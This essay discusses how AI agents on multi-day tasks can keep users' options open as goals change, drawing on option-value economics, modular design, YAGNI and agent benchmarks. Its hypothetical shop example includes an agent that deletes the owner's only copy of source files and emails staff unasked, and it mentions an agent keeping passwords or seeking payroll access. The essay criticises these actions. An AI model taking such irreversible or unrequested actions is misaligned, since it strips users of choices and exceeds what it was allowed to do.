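# Keeping options open when an AI agent expects the user's goals to change

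## Long tasks, changing goals and what it means to keep options open

When an AI agent works on one job for several days, the user's goals may change before it finishes. Keeping options open means doing the work in a way that lets the user change course without too much rework. Work that is easy to change usually takes longer to build than work that does only one thing, and software designers debated whether the flexibility was worth the extra time long before AI agents wrote software.

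People use the word "agent" loosely. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) gives a working definition of an agent as a system that pursues goals for a user or another system by planning and carrying out, on its own, actions that call on other systems and change their state. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses the word similarly, but only for language models that use tools, follow plans of many steps and leave visible effects, such as new files and sent messages. Ordinary chat doesn't count. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent's bad step may already have changed the company's accounts.

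Delegating a task means handing over the work along with some authority to make decisions about it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) also includes responsibility, accountability, clear roles and clarity of intent in its definition. It notes that when a request is coarse, the agent may have to break it into smaller tasks itself. Doing so involves decisions that the user may never see. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes long-running delegation, in which the user hands over a goal, perhaps only partly specified, and agents work on it until they have achieved it or have reason to stop, for instance because it is no longer worth pursuing.

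Jobs of this length exist, though they are not typical. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive at the marketing agency Monks describes unsupervised coding runs of 36 to 48 hours. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) reports a run of several days and more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing, in which agents produced a playable first-person shooter. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September 2026 the company had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a follow-up of the same title that November, OpenAI put the unaided success rate at 46% for research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and at 35% for those that take four to eight. By contrast, the median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted around 45 seconds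 when Anthropic measured it in early 2026.

The chance that a user's goals will change during a task depends more on how long the agent runs than on how long a person would take to do the same work. If an agent does a person's four-day job in an afternoon, the user has had only that afternoon to change their mind. At Monks, staff write the requirements before a run starts, and the agents then test their code against those original requirements for days. These tests catch faulty code, but they cannot catch a requirement that stopped being true on the second day.

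### A four-day job

Suppose the owner of a clothing shop asks an agent on Monday to build, over four days, a tool that turns the shop's sales into a weekly report. The tool will read the CSV files (plain text tables, one line per sale) that the till exports. On Wednesday the owner asks for the report to cover several shops, handle two currencies, and read from a live database instead of exported files.

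By then the agent has made a number of choices that it never discussed with the owner:

- The data format. Each stored sale is a date, a product and a bare number, with no field for the shop or the currency.
- The module boundaries. One part of the program reads the files; another does the arithmetic and draws the charts.
- A published interface, meaning a fixed address and format through which other programs can fetch the weekly total. The accountant's spreadsheet already does so.
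- Deleted source files. After importing the CSV files the agent deleted them to save space, and the owner has no other copy.
- Emails to staff. On Tuesday evening the agent told six shop assistants to export the day's sales at closing time.

Most of this was reasonable given the agent's best understanding at the time of what the user wanted, but the deletion was careless no matter what the user wanted.

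### Why the goal moves

The owner could have sent Wednesday's message for several reasons. Perhaps they always had three shops and didn't think to mention it. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar problem among people, where a more experienced person misjudges what the other knows and under-specifies the request. Or perhaps the owner saw a first draft of the report on Tuesday and realised that a comparison between shops would be more useful than a total for one. In *DynaRev*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston and rules out overnight flights only after seeing the candidates. The traveller later allows them if daytime flights cost over $150 more, and later still insists on nonstop. Or perhaps the owner's circumstances changed because they bought a shop across the border on Tuesday.

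Goal uncertainty means that the agent does not know what the user wants now or will want later. In the simplest case, the goal is fixed and the agent doesn't know part of it, as with the forgotten shops. A goal change occurs when the user asks for something different after work has begun. Wednesday's message is a goal change whichever history is true, because the request changes in all of them. But the owner who forgot to mention two shops has wanted the same thing since Monday, and one question at the start would have revealed it. No question on Monday could have revealed a preference that the owner formed on Tuesday by looking at a draft. Asking about possible new shops might have produced a guess at best.

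Tests of agents tend to blur the difference between a goal that changes and a fixed goal revealed in stages, which matters when reading their scores. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) interrupts agents partway through web tasks with new instructions, but the goal stays fixed, because the opening request and later messages are designed to mean the same as one original request. Zhang and colleagues designed DynaRev to test more than a split-up instruction, and many of its 181 tasks do replace an earlier requirement with a different one. But 76 of the tasks only add requirements, and these were also made by holding back parts of a complete goal. Both teams wrote the revisions in advance, so no simulated user learns anything from what the agent shows them. The results still show that keeping up with a changing request is hard, as the five models tested on DynaRev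 met every requirement in between 28% and 43% of tasks.

Zhai and colleagues use five kinds of goal change in their experiments. An addition extends the request, for example when the owner wants the other shops covered too. A restriction narrows what is acceptable, such as requiring the report to fit on one page. A substitution replaces one requirement with another, such as using the live database instead of the CSV files. A cancellation drops a requirement, such as the charts. A change of priority keeps every requirement but changes which comes first, for example when the owner needs the tax totals by Thursday and can wait for the rest.

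Under this scheme, Wednesday's message contains two additions and a substitution. These labels describe the request but are a poor guide to the work it requires. For example, a second currency counts as an addition, but it makes every number the agent has stored without a currency ambiguous.

The harm done by a given kind of revision seems to depend on what the agent has already done. Zhai and colleagues compared an agent that ignored the revision with one that knew the revised request from the start, scoring both from 1 to 5. The gap was small for additions (3.19 against 3.94) and widest for cancellations (2.06 against 4.94). Zou and colleagues found nearly the opposite for withdrawn requirements, where agents that never heard about the withdrawal still did comparatively well. The difference in set-up probably explains the disagreement. Zhai and colleagues wrote each revision to contradict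 something the agent had just done in a simulated office, such as sending out a proposal, while the interruptions in Zou and colleagues' web tasks left earlier progress valid. Cancelling a dinner after the proposal has gone out matters more than cancelling charts the agent hasn't yet shown to anyone.

An agent can also fail by mixing the old request with the new one, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) call intent drift in *When Users Change Their Minds*. In 627 test cases, the mean score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations filled up with replaced and withdrawn instructions. Much of the problem is keeping track of which instructions still apply. A method that writes out the current requirements before the agent answers raised scores on another test set from 0.367 to 0.467. But an agent that tracked the instructions perfectly would still have two days of existing work to deal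 with. *GitHarness* (2026) notes that an agent that keeps its full history risks carrying obsolete results forward, while one that starts again throws away work it could have reused.

### Undoing, replacing and redoing

Rework effort is what it takes to bring existing work into line with a changed goal. Three easily confused properties affect it. An action is reversible if someone can undo it and restore exactly what was there before. Work is modular if someone can replace one part without changing the others. Work is easily revisable if someone can alter or redo all of it with little effort, by any method.

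Saving every version of a program helps only if the owner later wants to go back to one. Suppose the agent writes the sales tool as one long, tangled program and saves each version. A single command restores Monday's version, so the edits are reversible. But Monday's version doesn't handle a second currency either. To add one, someone has to search the whole program, because it has no separable parts and is too long to rewrite quickly.

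Modularity helps with changes that fall within one module. Suppose the agent has divided the tool cleanly into a file reader, a calculator, a chart-maker and a mailer. The owner can have the mailer replaced on Wednesday without disturbing the charts, though Tuesday's emails stay sent. The second currency affects the reader, the calculator and the charts, so the clean boundaries save little work there. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a code-search program that at first handles only Python. Each new language forces a cascade of rewrites if the agent has scattered Python-specific logic through the program, but is easy to add if the agent foresaw the change and put the reading of languages in a replaceable module. The paper also describes a search program that matches strings of text, which works until the user wants to search by the structure of the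 code and the whole architecture has to be replaced.

Work can also be quick to revise without being reversible or modular. If an agent overwrites a forty-line script that isn't divided into parts and keeps no copy, nobody can restore the old version or swap out one part, but the agent can write a new script in two minutes. For small pieces of work, this may be all the flexibility anyone needs, and it holds for larger pieces as agents get faster.

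Single actions need a finer division than reversible and irreversible. The agent can restore a deleted draft but not a deleted original, and actions like Tuesday's emails fall in between. They are compensable, meaning that a correction makes up for them, though it takes some time and tries the staff's patience.

The options that matter here are the user's, which can differ from the agent's. If the agent keeps the database password after the job is over, or asks for payroll access in case a later request needs it, it can do more, but the user gains no new choices. A flexible design also does the user little good if only the agent can understand it. Keeping the user's options open means that when their goals change, they can still get what they now want, even if that means stopping the job and giving the files to somebody else.

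### Three positions

What should the agent have done on Monday, if it knew that a message like Wednesday's might come?

One answer is that the agent should choose a flexible build, which takes longer at first so that some later changes take less time. For example, it would record a shop and a currency for every sale, even while there is only one of each. The extra hours create option value, the expected gain from being able to choose later, when more is known.

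Others think the agent should build only what the owner asked for, as quickly and simply as it can. They argue that most guesses about the future turn out wrong, and that someone must read, test and maintain the extra structure whether or not the second shop ever opens.

The remaining position is to leave unsettled choices to the user. When the request doesn't specify what to do, the agent asks, lays out the alternatives, or postpones the step. It might then have asked one question about other shops on Monday, and paused on Tuesday before deleting the files and writing to the staff.

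## The case for building work that can be changed

The case for a flexible build rests on a result from economics. When someone can't reverse a choice but will know more later, leaving the choice open has a value that a plain comparison of average benefits omits. Economists worked this out in the 1970s for decisions about motorways and forests. At about the same time, software designers were arguing for changeable programs for different reasons, and the two arguments were combined around 2000.

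### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Suppose a government could build a motorway through a public forest. It knows roughly what the road is worth, but not what the forest will be worth to people in twenty years. The usual method is to average the forest's possible values, then choose the road or the forest, whichever is worth more. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), used the Paris ring road as an example and proved that planners who replace unknown values with averages make irreversible choices too often. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), reached the same result for the development of wild land.

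The averages leave out the government's ability to decide later. A government that keeps the forest can still build the road in ten years if the forest turns out to matter little, but one that has felled the forest no longer has a choice. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, used the averages anyway. An agent makes the same mistake when it builds as though its current reading of a request were certain.

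For example, suppose an agent has to choose between designs A and B. The right design is worth 10 to the owner and the wrong one is worth nothing. The owner's goal will stay A with probability 0.6 and become B with probability 0.4, so committing to A now is worth 6 on average and committing to B is worth 4. If the agent can instead wait to find out which goal is the real one, and waiting lowers the value by 2, it can then build the right design for a value of 10 − 2 = 8, so it should wait. Waiting is better than committing to A as long as it lowers the value by less than 4.

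Even an owner who doesn't mind risk should prefer 8 to 6, because both figures are plain averages. But delay only helps if it teaches the agent something. If the agent learns nothing, it loses 2, picks A anyway, and ends up with 4. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, likewise says that delay gains nothing unless it reduces ignorance.

The agent often can't be sure that waiting will bring news. If there is a probability r that the owner's goal becomes clear in the meantime, waiting is worth 6 + 4r minus the 2 lost by waiting, so it makes sense only if r is above one half. Waiting is also less useful when the agent is already fairly sure of the goal. If the goal were 90% likely to stay A, even perfect information would add only 1.

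Fisher writes the general formula as a difference between two averages:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

E is the average over all possible outcomes. On the left, the agent chooses after seeing the outcome, and on the right it chooses before. The left side can never be smaller, because an agent that sees the outcome first can always ignore it. In the example, the difference is 10 − 6 = 4.

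Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In their opening example, a factory costs 1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 today, and from next year it will sell for either 300 or 100, permanently and with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, a factory built today is worth 2,200 on average, a profit of 600. The firm would do better to wait a year and build only if the price rises, although the usual advice would be to build now. If it waits, it makes 1,700 half the time and nothing the other half, which averages 850, or about 773 in today's money. Building now gives up the option to wait, and Dixit and Pindyck argue that a firm should count that lost option as part of the cost of investing.

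Dixit and Pindyck's measure is easy to confuse with Arrow and Fisher's. In the example of designs A and B, Arrow and Fisher's measure is 4, the value of learning to an agent that has already decided to wait. Dixit and Pindyck's is only 2, the value of being allowed to wait after subtracting what the agent loses by waiting. Fisher argued that the two are formally equivalent, but according to the OECD chapter, Christian Traeger (2014) proved that they differ, as they do in this example. An agent that counted the 4 and ignored the loss from delay would put off far too much.

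In the clothing shop example, this argument applies most clearly to the deleted CSV files. Keeping them until Friday would have used a little disk space, and by then the agent would probably have learned whether anyone needed them.

The original argument fits the rest of the job less well. Fisher and Hanemann, in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), point out that it assumes independent learning, meaning that the information arrives whether or not anybody builds. That holds when the owner might buy a shop across the border on Tuesday, but not when the owner discovers from a draft that a comparison between shops would be more useful than a total. If the agent had waited, the owner would have had no draft to learn from. A flexible build is better than waiting in this case because the owner sees a draft on Tuesday and can still ask for something different on Wednesday.

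Delay can also remove options. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should put off controlling greenhouse gases until the science improves. Both acting and waiting carry irreversible losses, since money spent on controls is hard to recover and so is a cooler climate. Likewise, if the shop's tax totals are due on Thursday, an agent that waits until Friday to learn the owner's wishes has decided for the owner that the totals will be late.

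Evidence on how large option values are in practice is scarce and mixed. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forests right. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues found that the compensation people wanted for committing now, instead of waiting to learn more, came to over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The survey had only 158 respondents. The Costa Rican result suggests that an agent should understand the present request properly before making calculations about future ones.

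### When nobody knows what the user will want

The shop owner may be unsure of their own taste, rather than of a fact about the world as in the forest example. Kreps, in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), studied people who choose a menu now and pick something from it later. Somebody who is sure they'll want fish gains nothing from a restaurant also serving chicken, but somebody who isn't sure may strictly prefer a restaurant with both dishes to either a fish-only or a chicken-only one.

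Kreps assumed that adding items to a menu never makes it worse. A further, more technical assumption is that if some extra items add nothing to a menu, they still add nothing after the menu has grown in other ways. Kreps proved that anyone whose choices fit these assumptions behaves as if they were adding up over a list of possible future tastes:

V(M) = Σₛ max u(x, s), taking the best x in M for each s

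M is the menu, s is a taste the person might turn out to have, and u(x, s) is the worth of item x to someone with that taste, weighted by how likely that taste is. Suppose the owner will want a single total with probability 0.6 and a comparison of shops with probability 0.4, and that either is worth 10 if wanted. Work that supports only the total is worth 6, work that supports only the comparison is worth 4, and work that supports both is worth 10. These are the same numbers as in the choice between A and B, because work that supports both lets the owner choose after finding out what they want. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) applies similar reasoning to nature and finds that uncertainty about future preferences can be a powerful motive for conservation.

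Nobody can list the tastes in advance, but Kreps later reinterpreted the theory as a model of unforeseen contingencies, in which a person wants the larger menu without being able to name what might happen. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini built on that reading in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001). In Kreps's version, many different lists of tastes could explain the same choices. They showed that with a richer set of menus, the choices identify essentially one list.

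An agent can therefore value flexibility without predicting Wednesday's message. But the theorem doesn't show which menu to enlarge, and it leaves out the work of enlarging one. Dekel and colleagues also allow for people who sometimes prefer a smaller menu. A shop owner, for example, might well want a report that the staff can't reconfigure.

### When more information doesn't favour flexibility

Jones and Ostroy's *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (1984) relates the value of flexibility to how much a person expects to learn. Epstein's *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) showed that expecting to learn more does not always mean an agent should make fewer commitments now.

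Epstein compared pairs of problems that had the same uncertainty and differed only in how much the decision-maker would learn before a second decision. Here, one source of information counts as more informative than another only if everyone who uses it, whatever their aims, does at least as well as they would with the other.

When an irreversible choice is all-or-nothing, anyone who would hold off when expecting a little information would also hold off when expecting more. Expecting to learn more also favors committing to less now for a planner who can pave over some farmland now and more later, and for a producer who can order machines now or pay a higher price for them later. The more the producer expects to learn, the smaller the first order, even though the early machines are cheaper.

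Savings are different, because the prospect of better information can lead someone to save either more or less. Suppose a person spends part of their wealth now, invests the rest, and will learn more about the return on long-term investments before deciding how much to leave invested. Better information makes each pound saved more useful, which is a reason to save more, but it also makes the saver better off in the future, which is a reason to spend more today. Epstein found that the outcome depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its worth to someone as they get richer. The prospect of better information increases saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, reduces it if above 1, and makes no difference at exactly 1. Similarly, if an agent holds back part of a fixed budget of hours for Wednesday and will know exactly what the owner wants by then,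 each hour in reserve is more useful, but the agent may also need fewer of them.

Epstein's other exception is a factory that must order machines before it learns the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, expecting to learn the price before hiring is a reason to order fewer machines. If they can't, it may be a reason to order more, because a factory with too few machines couldn't take advantage of a high price.

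Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), replied that the exceptions are narrow. In their view the factory only appears to be an exception, because under their definition the smallest amount of machinery is not necessarily the most flexible. They think the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a more usable test. The prospect of learning favours flexibility if information is worth more to somebody who has more flexibility. The shop's data format easily passes this test, because learning that the owner has three shops is worth more to an agent that can fill in a shop field than to one that would have to start again.

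### When the extra hours pay

Keeping options open in software usually means doing more now, such as adding fields and boundaries that the present request doesn't need, whereas in the forest it means doing less. A wrong software design is also usually still worth something, because the agent can rework it.

Suppose that in the choice between A and B, the agent can turn a finished A into B, but the rework reduces the value of the result by 3. Committing to A is then worth 10 with probability 0.6 and 7 with probability 0.4, which averages 8.8, more than the 8 from waiting. Waiting now saves at most 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, the chance of a change times the loss from rework. Easy rework therefore removes most of the reason to wait, and building flexibly means doing extra work early to make later rework easier.

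Manufacturers face a similar trade-off. *Optimal Investment Strategies for Product-Flexible and Dedicated Manufacturing Systems under Demand Uncertainty* (Hagspiel, 2011) models a firm that can buy either cheap equipment for one product or more expensive equipment that switches between two products at no cost.

The rule for an agent is easy to derive. Let k be the extra hours that a flexible build takes, and p the chance that the goal changes once before the work is done. A change costs Rn hours of rework on a narrow build and Rf hours on a flexible one. On average, then, the narrow build costs p × Rn hours beyond the basic job, and the flexible build costs k + p × Rf. The flexible build is cheaper if

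k < p(Rn − Rf)

With k = 3, Rn = 12 and Rf = 4, the flexible build saves time on average when the chance of a change is above 3/8. If the chance is one half, the narrow build takes 6 extra hours on average and the flexible build takes 5.

This version is too generous, because it assumes that the agent prepared for whatever change arrives. An agent that has made room for more shops may find that the owner wants the report by text message. Let q be the chance that a change, if one comes, is a foreseen change, meaning one of the kind the agent designed for. If it isn't, the agent has to do all the rework of a narrow build and spend u more hours working around structure that has turned out to be useless. With u = 1, the extra hours come to:

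| What happens | Narrow build | Flexible build |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 3 |
| Foreseen change | 12 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Unforeseen change | 12 | 3 + 12 + 1 = 16 |

Weighting the last two rows by q and 1 − q gives the fuller rule:

k < p[q(Rn − Rf) − (1 − q)u]

If half of all changes are foreseen, the bracket comes to 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 hours and the threshold for p rises from 0.375 to about 0.86, so the structure is worth building only if the owner is very likely to change their mind. If q is below about 0.44, the three extra hours save less time than they take, even when a change is certain. If q is below one in nine, the structure does more harm than good even if it takes no time to build. k should also include the ongoing work the structure adds, whether or not a change comes.

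So this position depends largely on whether agents can guess the direction of change. They may be able to guess better without making detailed predictions. In *Decision Flexibility* (1995), Chavez and Shachter propose varying the information behind a plan and seeing how this affects the plan, to get clues about how it would cope with unanticipated uncertainties. An agent could do something similar by inventing ten plausible messages from the owner and checking how much of the design each would disrupt.

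Successive changes make flexibility more attractive, because the agent builds the structure once and may use it several times. If N is the average number of changes that the agent expects, N takes the place of p:

k < N[q(Rn − Rf) − (1 − q)u]

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a change on each of three days. The chance of at least one change is about 66%, well below the 86% threshold, so an agent that considered only whether the goal would change would choose the narrow build. But the average number of changes is 0.9. The structure saves 3.5 hours per change, or 3.15 hours on average, and takes 3 hours to build, so building it saves slightly more time than it takes.

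That sum is right only if the structure survives every change. An unforeseen change on Tuesday might force the agent to tear it out, and then it would save nothing on Wednesday or Thursday. One change can also make the next easier to foresee, as when an owner who has asked for a second shop later asks for a third. A more careful agent would estimate the saving from each possible change separately and add up the results.

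The argument for waiting also applies to building in flexibility. If the agent spends three hours on Monday adding structure to make its work easier to change, it can't get those hours back, and by Tuesday it will know more about whether the job needs that structure. If adding it on Tuesday would take hardly any more work, the agent should wait. Flexibility is most worth building on Monday for choices that quickly become harder to change.

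Faster agents need less time for both rework and the extra structure, so speed alone doesn't settle the question in favour of the narrow build. If an agent works ten times as fast, k, Rn, Rf and u all shrink by the same factor, so the threshold stays the same and less time is at stake either way. Speed then affects the choice only indirectly, because a shorter job lowers p. But some rework doesn't get any faster, such as the accountant's repairs to a spreadsheet that reads the weekly total. Deadlines can also lower the threshold. If an hour lost on Thursday hurts twice as much as an hour lost on Monday, the threshold in the simple rule halves, from 0.375 to about 0.19.

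The rule works best on one decision at a time. Suppose that recording a shop and a currency for each sale takes 20 minutes on Monday and would save 5 hours if the owner expands. That is worth doing if the chance of expansion is above about 7%. Now suppose that a reader able to take sales from any kind of file or database takes 6 hours to build and would save 4. That isn't worth doing even if the owner is certain to need it, because it takes longer than it saves. An agent that made a single choice between flexible and narrow work would get one of these two decisions wrong.

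### Modules as separate options

Modularity can raise q, because an agent that divides its work well only has to guess which decision will change, not what will replace it. The classic argument for this is David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972).

Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. The program reads lines of text, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. Most programmers would divide it by step, with one module to read, another to rotate, and others to sort and print. In the other division, each module hides a decision that might change. For example, only one module depends on how the program stores the lines. The others get a particular character of a particular word by calling that module.

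Both designs can do the job, but they differ in how much work it takes to change a decision later. Changing how the lines are stored means altering every module in the division by step, because they all work directly on the stored text, but only one module in Parnas's division. Parnas advised starting with a list of design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change, and giving each its own module. Parnas acknowledged that passing every request from module to module can make a program much slower unless its builders take care.

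The sales tool is divided by step into a reader, a calculator, a chart-maker and a mailer, which is why a second currency affects most of them. An agent that followed Parnas would have asked on Monday which decisions might change, and the way the tool represents money is a good candidate. If one module handled everything about amounts, including how to store, add and print them, a second currency would mostly mean changing that module. Somebody would still have to decide which day's exchange rate to use, and whether the charts should show one converted total or two separate ones. The move from CSV files to a live database would be simpler if only the reader depended on where the sales data comes from. The agent could have prepared for that move without foreseeing a database, as long as it suspected that the source might change.

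Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark connected this to economics in *Design Rules* (2000), a history and theory of modular computers. Until the 1960s, customers who moved to a new IBM computer often had to rewrite all their programs. With the System/360, IBM set common rules for the whole range, so engineers could improve a processor or a disk drive without redesigning everything else. Baldwin and Clark treat each such part as an option, because someone can try a new version, keep it if it's better, and otherwise stay with the old one.

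Many small options are better than one large one. Suppose a tool has two parts, and a rewrite of either part is equally likely to improve the tool by 3 or worsen it by 3. If the agent can only replace the whole tool, then a quarter of the time both rewrites are good and it gains 6. Half the time they cancel out, and a quarter of the time both are bad and it keeps the old tool. The average gain is 1.5. If the agent can accept or reject each rewrite separately, the average gain is 1.5 per part, or 3 in total, because it can keep a good rewrite without also accepting a bad one. When the results follow a bell curve and don't affect each other, and the agent makes one attempt at each part, the value of these options grows with the square root of the number of parts, so four parts are worth twice as much as a single block of the same total size.

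Baldwin and Clark then subtract what it costs to use the options. In slightly simplified form, the net option value of a module is

σ√n × Q(t) − C × t − Z

Here σ measures how much the results of a redesign vary, n is the size of the module, and t is the number of versions tried. Q(t) is the expected gain from the best of those versions, in standard units, C is the cost of trying each one, and Z is the cost of adjusting other modules that depend on it. Agents make C small, so they can try more versions, although each extra version adds less. Q is about 0.40 for one attempt and 0.68 for two. Lowering C does not reduce Z when other people own the things that depend on the module.

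The common rules, which Baldwin and Clark call design rules, are also the weak point of a modular design. Designers have to settle them early so that the rest of the design can vary, which makes them the hardest part to change later. Dividing up the work therefore concentrates the inflexibility in a few shared decisions. If the user's goal changes in a way that requires changing one of those decisions, having separate modules doesn't help much.

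Kevin Sullivan, William Griswold, Yuanfang Cai and Ben Hallen applied this theory to software in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* (2001). They drew a grid for Parnas's index program showing which design decisions depend on which others, and included outside conditions that might force a change, such as the computer, the amount of text and users' needs. In Parnas's preferred design, the shared rules didn't depend on those conditions, so a change in the conditions affected only decisions hidden inside modules. Using Baldwin and Clark's formula, they estimated that this design had several times the option value of the division by step. They had to assume most of the figures in the formula, so the result supports Parnas's ranking of the two designs but doesn't measure what any real project saved.

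The same exercise works for the clothing shop. The outside conditions include the number of shops, the currencies they trade in, and where the sales data is kept. The published interface gives a single weekly total, which makes sense only while there is one shop and one currency. This shared rule depends on two of the conditions most likely to change, and the accountant's spreadsheet already relies on it. On Monday the agent could instead have published a list of totals, each labelled with a shop and a currency, even though the list would have had only one entry.

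## The case for doing only what is asked, as simply as possible

Some programmers would object to that list of totals. The owner has one shop and asked for one report, so the agent should publish one number, finish sooner, and add the list if a second shop opens. On this view, most of the preparation in a flexible build is wasted, and even the useful parts are usually built too early.

The position has a slogan, "you aren't gonna need it", or YAGNI. It comes from extreme programming, a style of software development from the late 1990s in which small teams release often, test constantly and let the design grow along with the program. In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, Kent Beck recalls that the slogan began with a colleague, Chet Hendrickson, who wanted to build the complicated version of something at once because the simple version would stop being enough in three weeks. Beck said "you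 aren't going to need it", and repeated it each time Hendrickson tried to explain why they would. The rule is about timing. Beck has no objection to design, and thinks that anyone who needs a structure now should build it.

### Four costs of building early

Martin Fowler (2015), in *Yagni*, explains the rule with a company that insures ships. Its programmers are adding storm risks to the pricing software, and they know that in six months they will have to price piracy as well. They could build piracy pricing now, while they are working on that part of the program. Fowler calls this a presumptive feature, meaning code for something that nobody can use yet, and counts four costs:

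- Building it. If the navy wipes out the pirates, the team has wasted two months of work.
- Delaying other work. The team could have spent those two months on software for selling storm insurance, which would then have started earning money two months sooner.
- Carrying it. The extra code makes the program around it harder to change and debug, and might add a couple of weeks to the sales software. The team pays this carrying cost on everything it builds until piracy pricing comes into use or, if that never happens, until somebody removes the code.
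- Repairing it. By the time the pirates come, the team may have learned that it should have built the feature differently.

Even when a team correctly guesses that it will need a feature, building it early delays other work and adds code the team must maintain until the feature is needed. People usually overlook both effects when they compare building a feature now with building it later.

Fowler estimates at least a two-thirds chance that a feature built for a presumed future need will prove unnecessary. His figure comes from work at Microsoft by Kohavi and colleagues, who found that only a third of the features they analysed improved what they were designed to improve. This is weak support for his estimate, because it shows that people often misjudge what will be useful but not how often users later ask for a feature that a programmer prepared for.

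In the clothing shop, delay also postpones the owner's feedback, because the owner finds out what they want by looking at a draft. If the agent skips three hours of preparation, it might show the owner a first report on Monday evening instead of Tuesday. The owner might then ask for a comparison between shops a day earlier, when there is less work to change. The rule for when a flexible build is worthwhile doesn't account for this, because it treats a goal change as equally likely and equally disruptive whichever way the agent builds.

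The same reasoning applies to preparations that add no visible feature. Programmers call these speculative generality, a term from the book *Refactoring* (1999) by Martin Fowler and others. An example is the reader that can take sales from any kind of file or database when the shop has only CSV files. Fowler objects that the programmer may never need the other cases, and that if they do turn up, they probably won't fit the general design. *Speculative Generality*, an essay on the programming site XP123, concedes that leaving such things out is also a bet, because the time saved on wrong guesses has to make up for the extra work when a guess would have been right.

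### Why clean code is exempt

Fowler applies YAGNI only to code that supports an unused feature and makes the program more complicated. The rule doesn't justify writing messy code, or skipping automated tests or refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Fowler thinks it does harm without tests and refactoring, because a team can only safely postpone work if its program is easy to change.

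So an agent that followed YAGNI could still put everything about money into one module, as Parnas would advise, if that made Monday's program easier to understand. The two sides differ more over the currency field. Fowler doesn't add fields before using them, but he also advises programmers to imagine the work they'd have to do later if they left something out. This usually persuades them to wait, but sometimes it reveals a small addition that is easy now and saves a lot of work later, such as keeping all error messages in one table in case somebody wants them translated. Recording a shop and a currency for each sale looks like another such addition, but the universal reader, which the build rule also rejected, does not.

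Agents may benefit from tidy code more than people do, because a fresh agent has to read the program again each time. In *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026), Edwards-Alexander tested the effect of tidying a program written entirely by agents, in which one file had grown to 17,155 lines. After each step of tidying, a new agent made the same small addition, which was then discarded. By the end, the number of tokens (fragments of words) the agent read to make the change had fallen by 83%, from about 160,000 to about 27,000. The file's contents had hardly shrunk, but the agent could now find the part it needed without reading the rest.

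The tidying saved about 40 cents per change but didn't make the agent any faster. Edwards-Alexander didn't measure how many tokens the tidying itself used, but estimated no more than five million. At that upper limit, and counting all tokens alike, it would take 38 similar changes to save as many tokens as the tidying used. A program that people will use for years may well go through that many changes, but a four-day job might not, so an agent can overdo tidiness as well as generality.

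### Do late changes cost more?

Postponing structure makes sense only if adding it later isn't much harder. The early extreme programmers said so too. *Economics Of Yagni*, a page on the C2 Wiki, where they worked out many of their ideas, argues for waiting but assumes that general code takes no more work to add later.

Adding structure before it is needed saves time on average only if delay would multiply the work by more than 1 divided by the chance of needing it. Suppose a piece of structure takes 3 hours to add on Monday, and the owner has an even chance of ever needing it. If it would also take 3 hours on Wednesday, waiting uses 1.5 hours on average, so the agent should wait. If it would take 5 hours on Wednesday, waiting uses 2.5 hours on average and is still better. Building on Monday saves time only if the same work would take more than 6 hours on Wednesday. If the chance of needing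 it were one in four, the work would have to take more than 12 hours on Wednesday.

Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) is the usual source for the belief that the multiple is far larger. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) report in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* that Boehm combined figures from large systems at IBM, Bell Labs and two other companies in the 1970s. On large projects, the cost of fixing an error rose about a hundredfold before the software was delivered. On small projects the curve was flatter. The companies' data points are unavailable, and it is sometimes unclear whether they measured hours or money. Later writers mostly repeated Boehm. Menzies and colleagues checked one table that cited nine supposed studies of the effect. They found that only one, Boehm's book, had data from real projects behind it, and that four were invented examples.

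Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. A typical project lasted two months and had a team of six. The developers logged their working time to the minute and recorded the stages at which each error was made and removed. If Boehm's curve still held, a mistake in the requirements would take far longer to fix during testing than during a requirements review.

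Requirements errors did not reliably take longer to fix when they were found later. The median fix took 13 minutes in the first review, 10 minutes when developers tested single parts of the program, 33 when they tested the parts together and 24 when they tested the whole system, but these differences were not statistically significant. The only significant difference among all the stages compared was for planning errors, which took 24 minutes to fix instead of 8 if they survived until the first tests.

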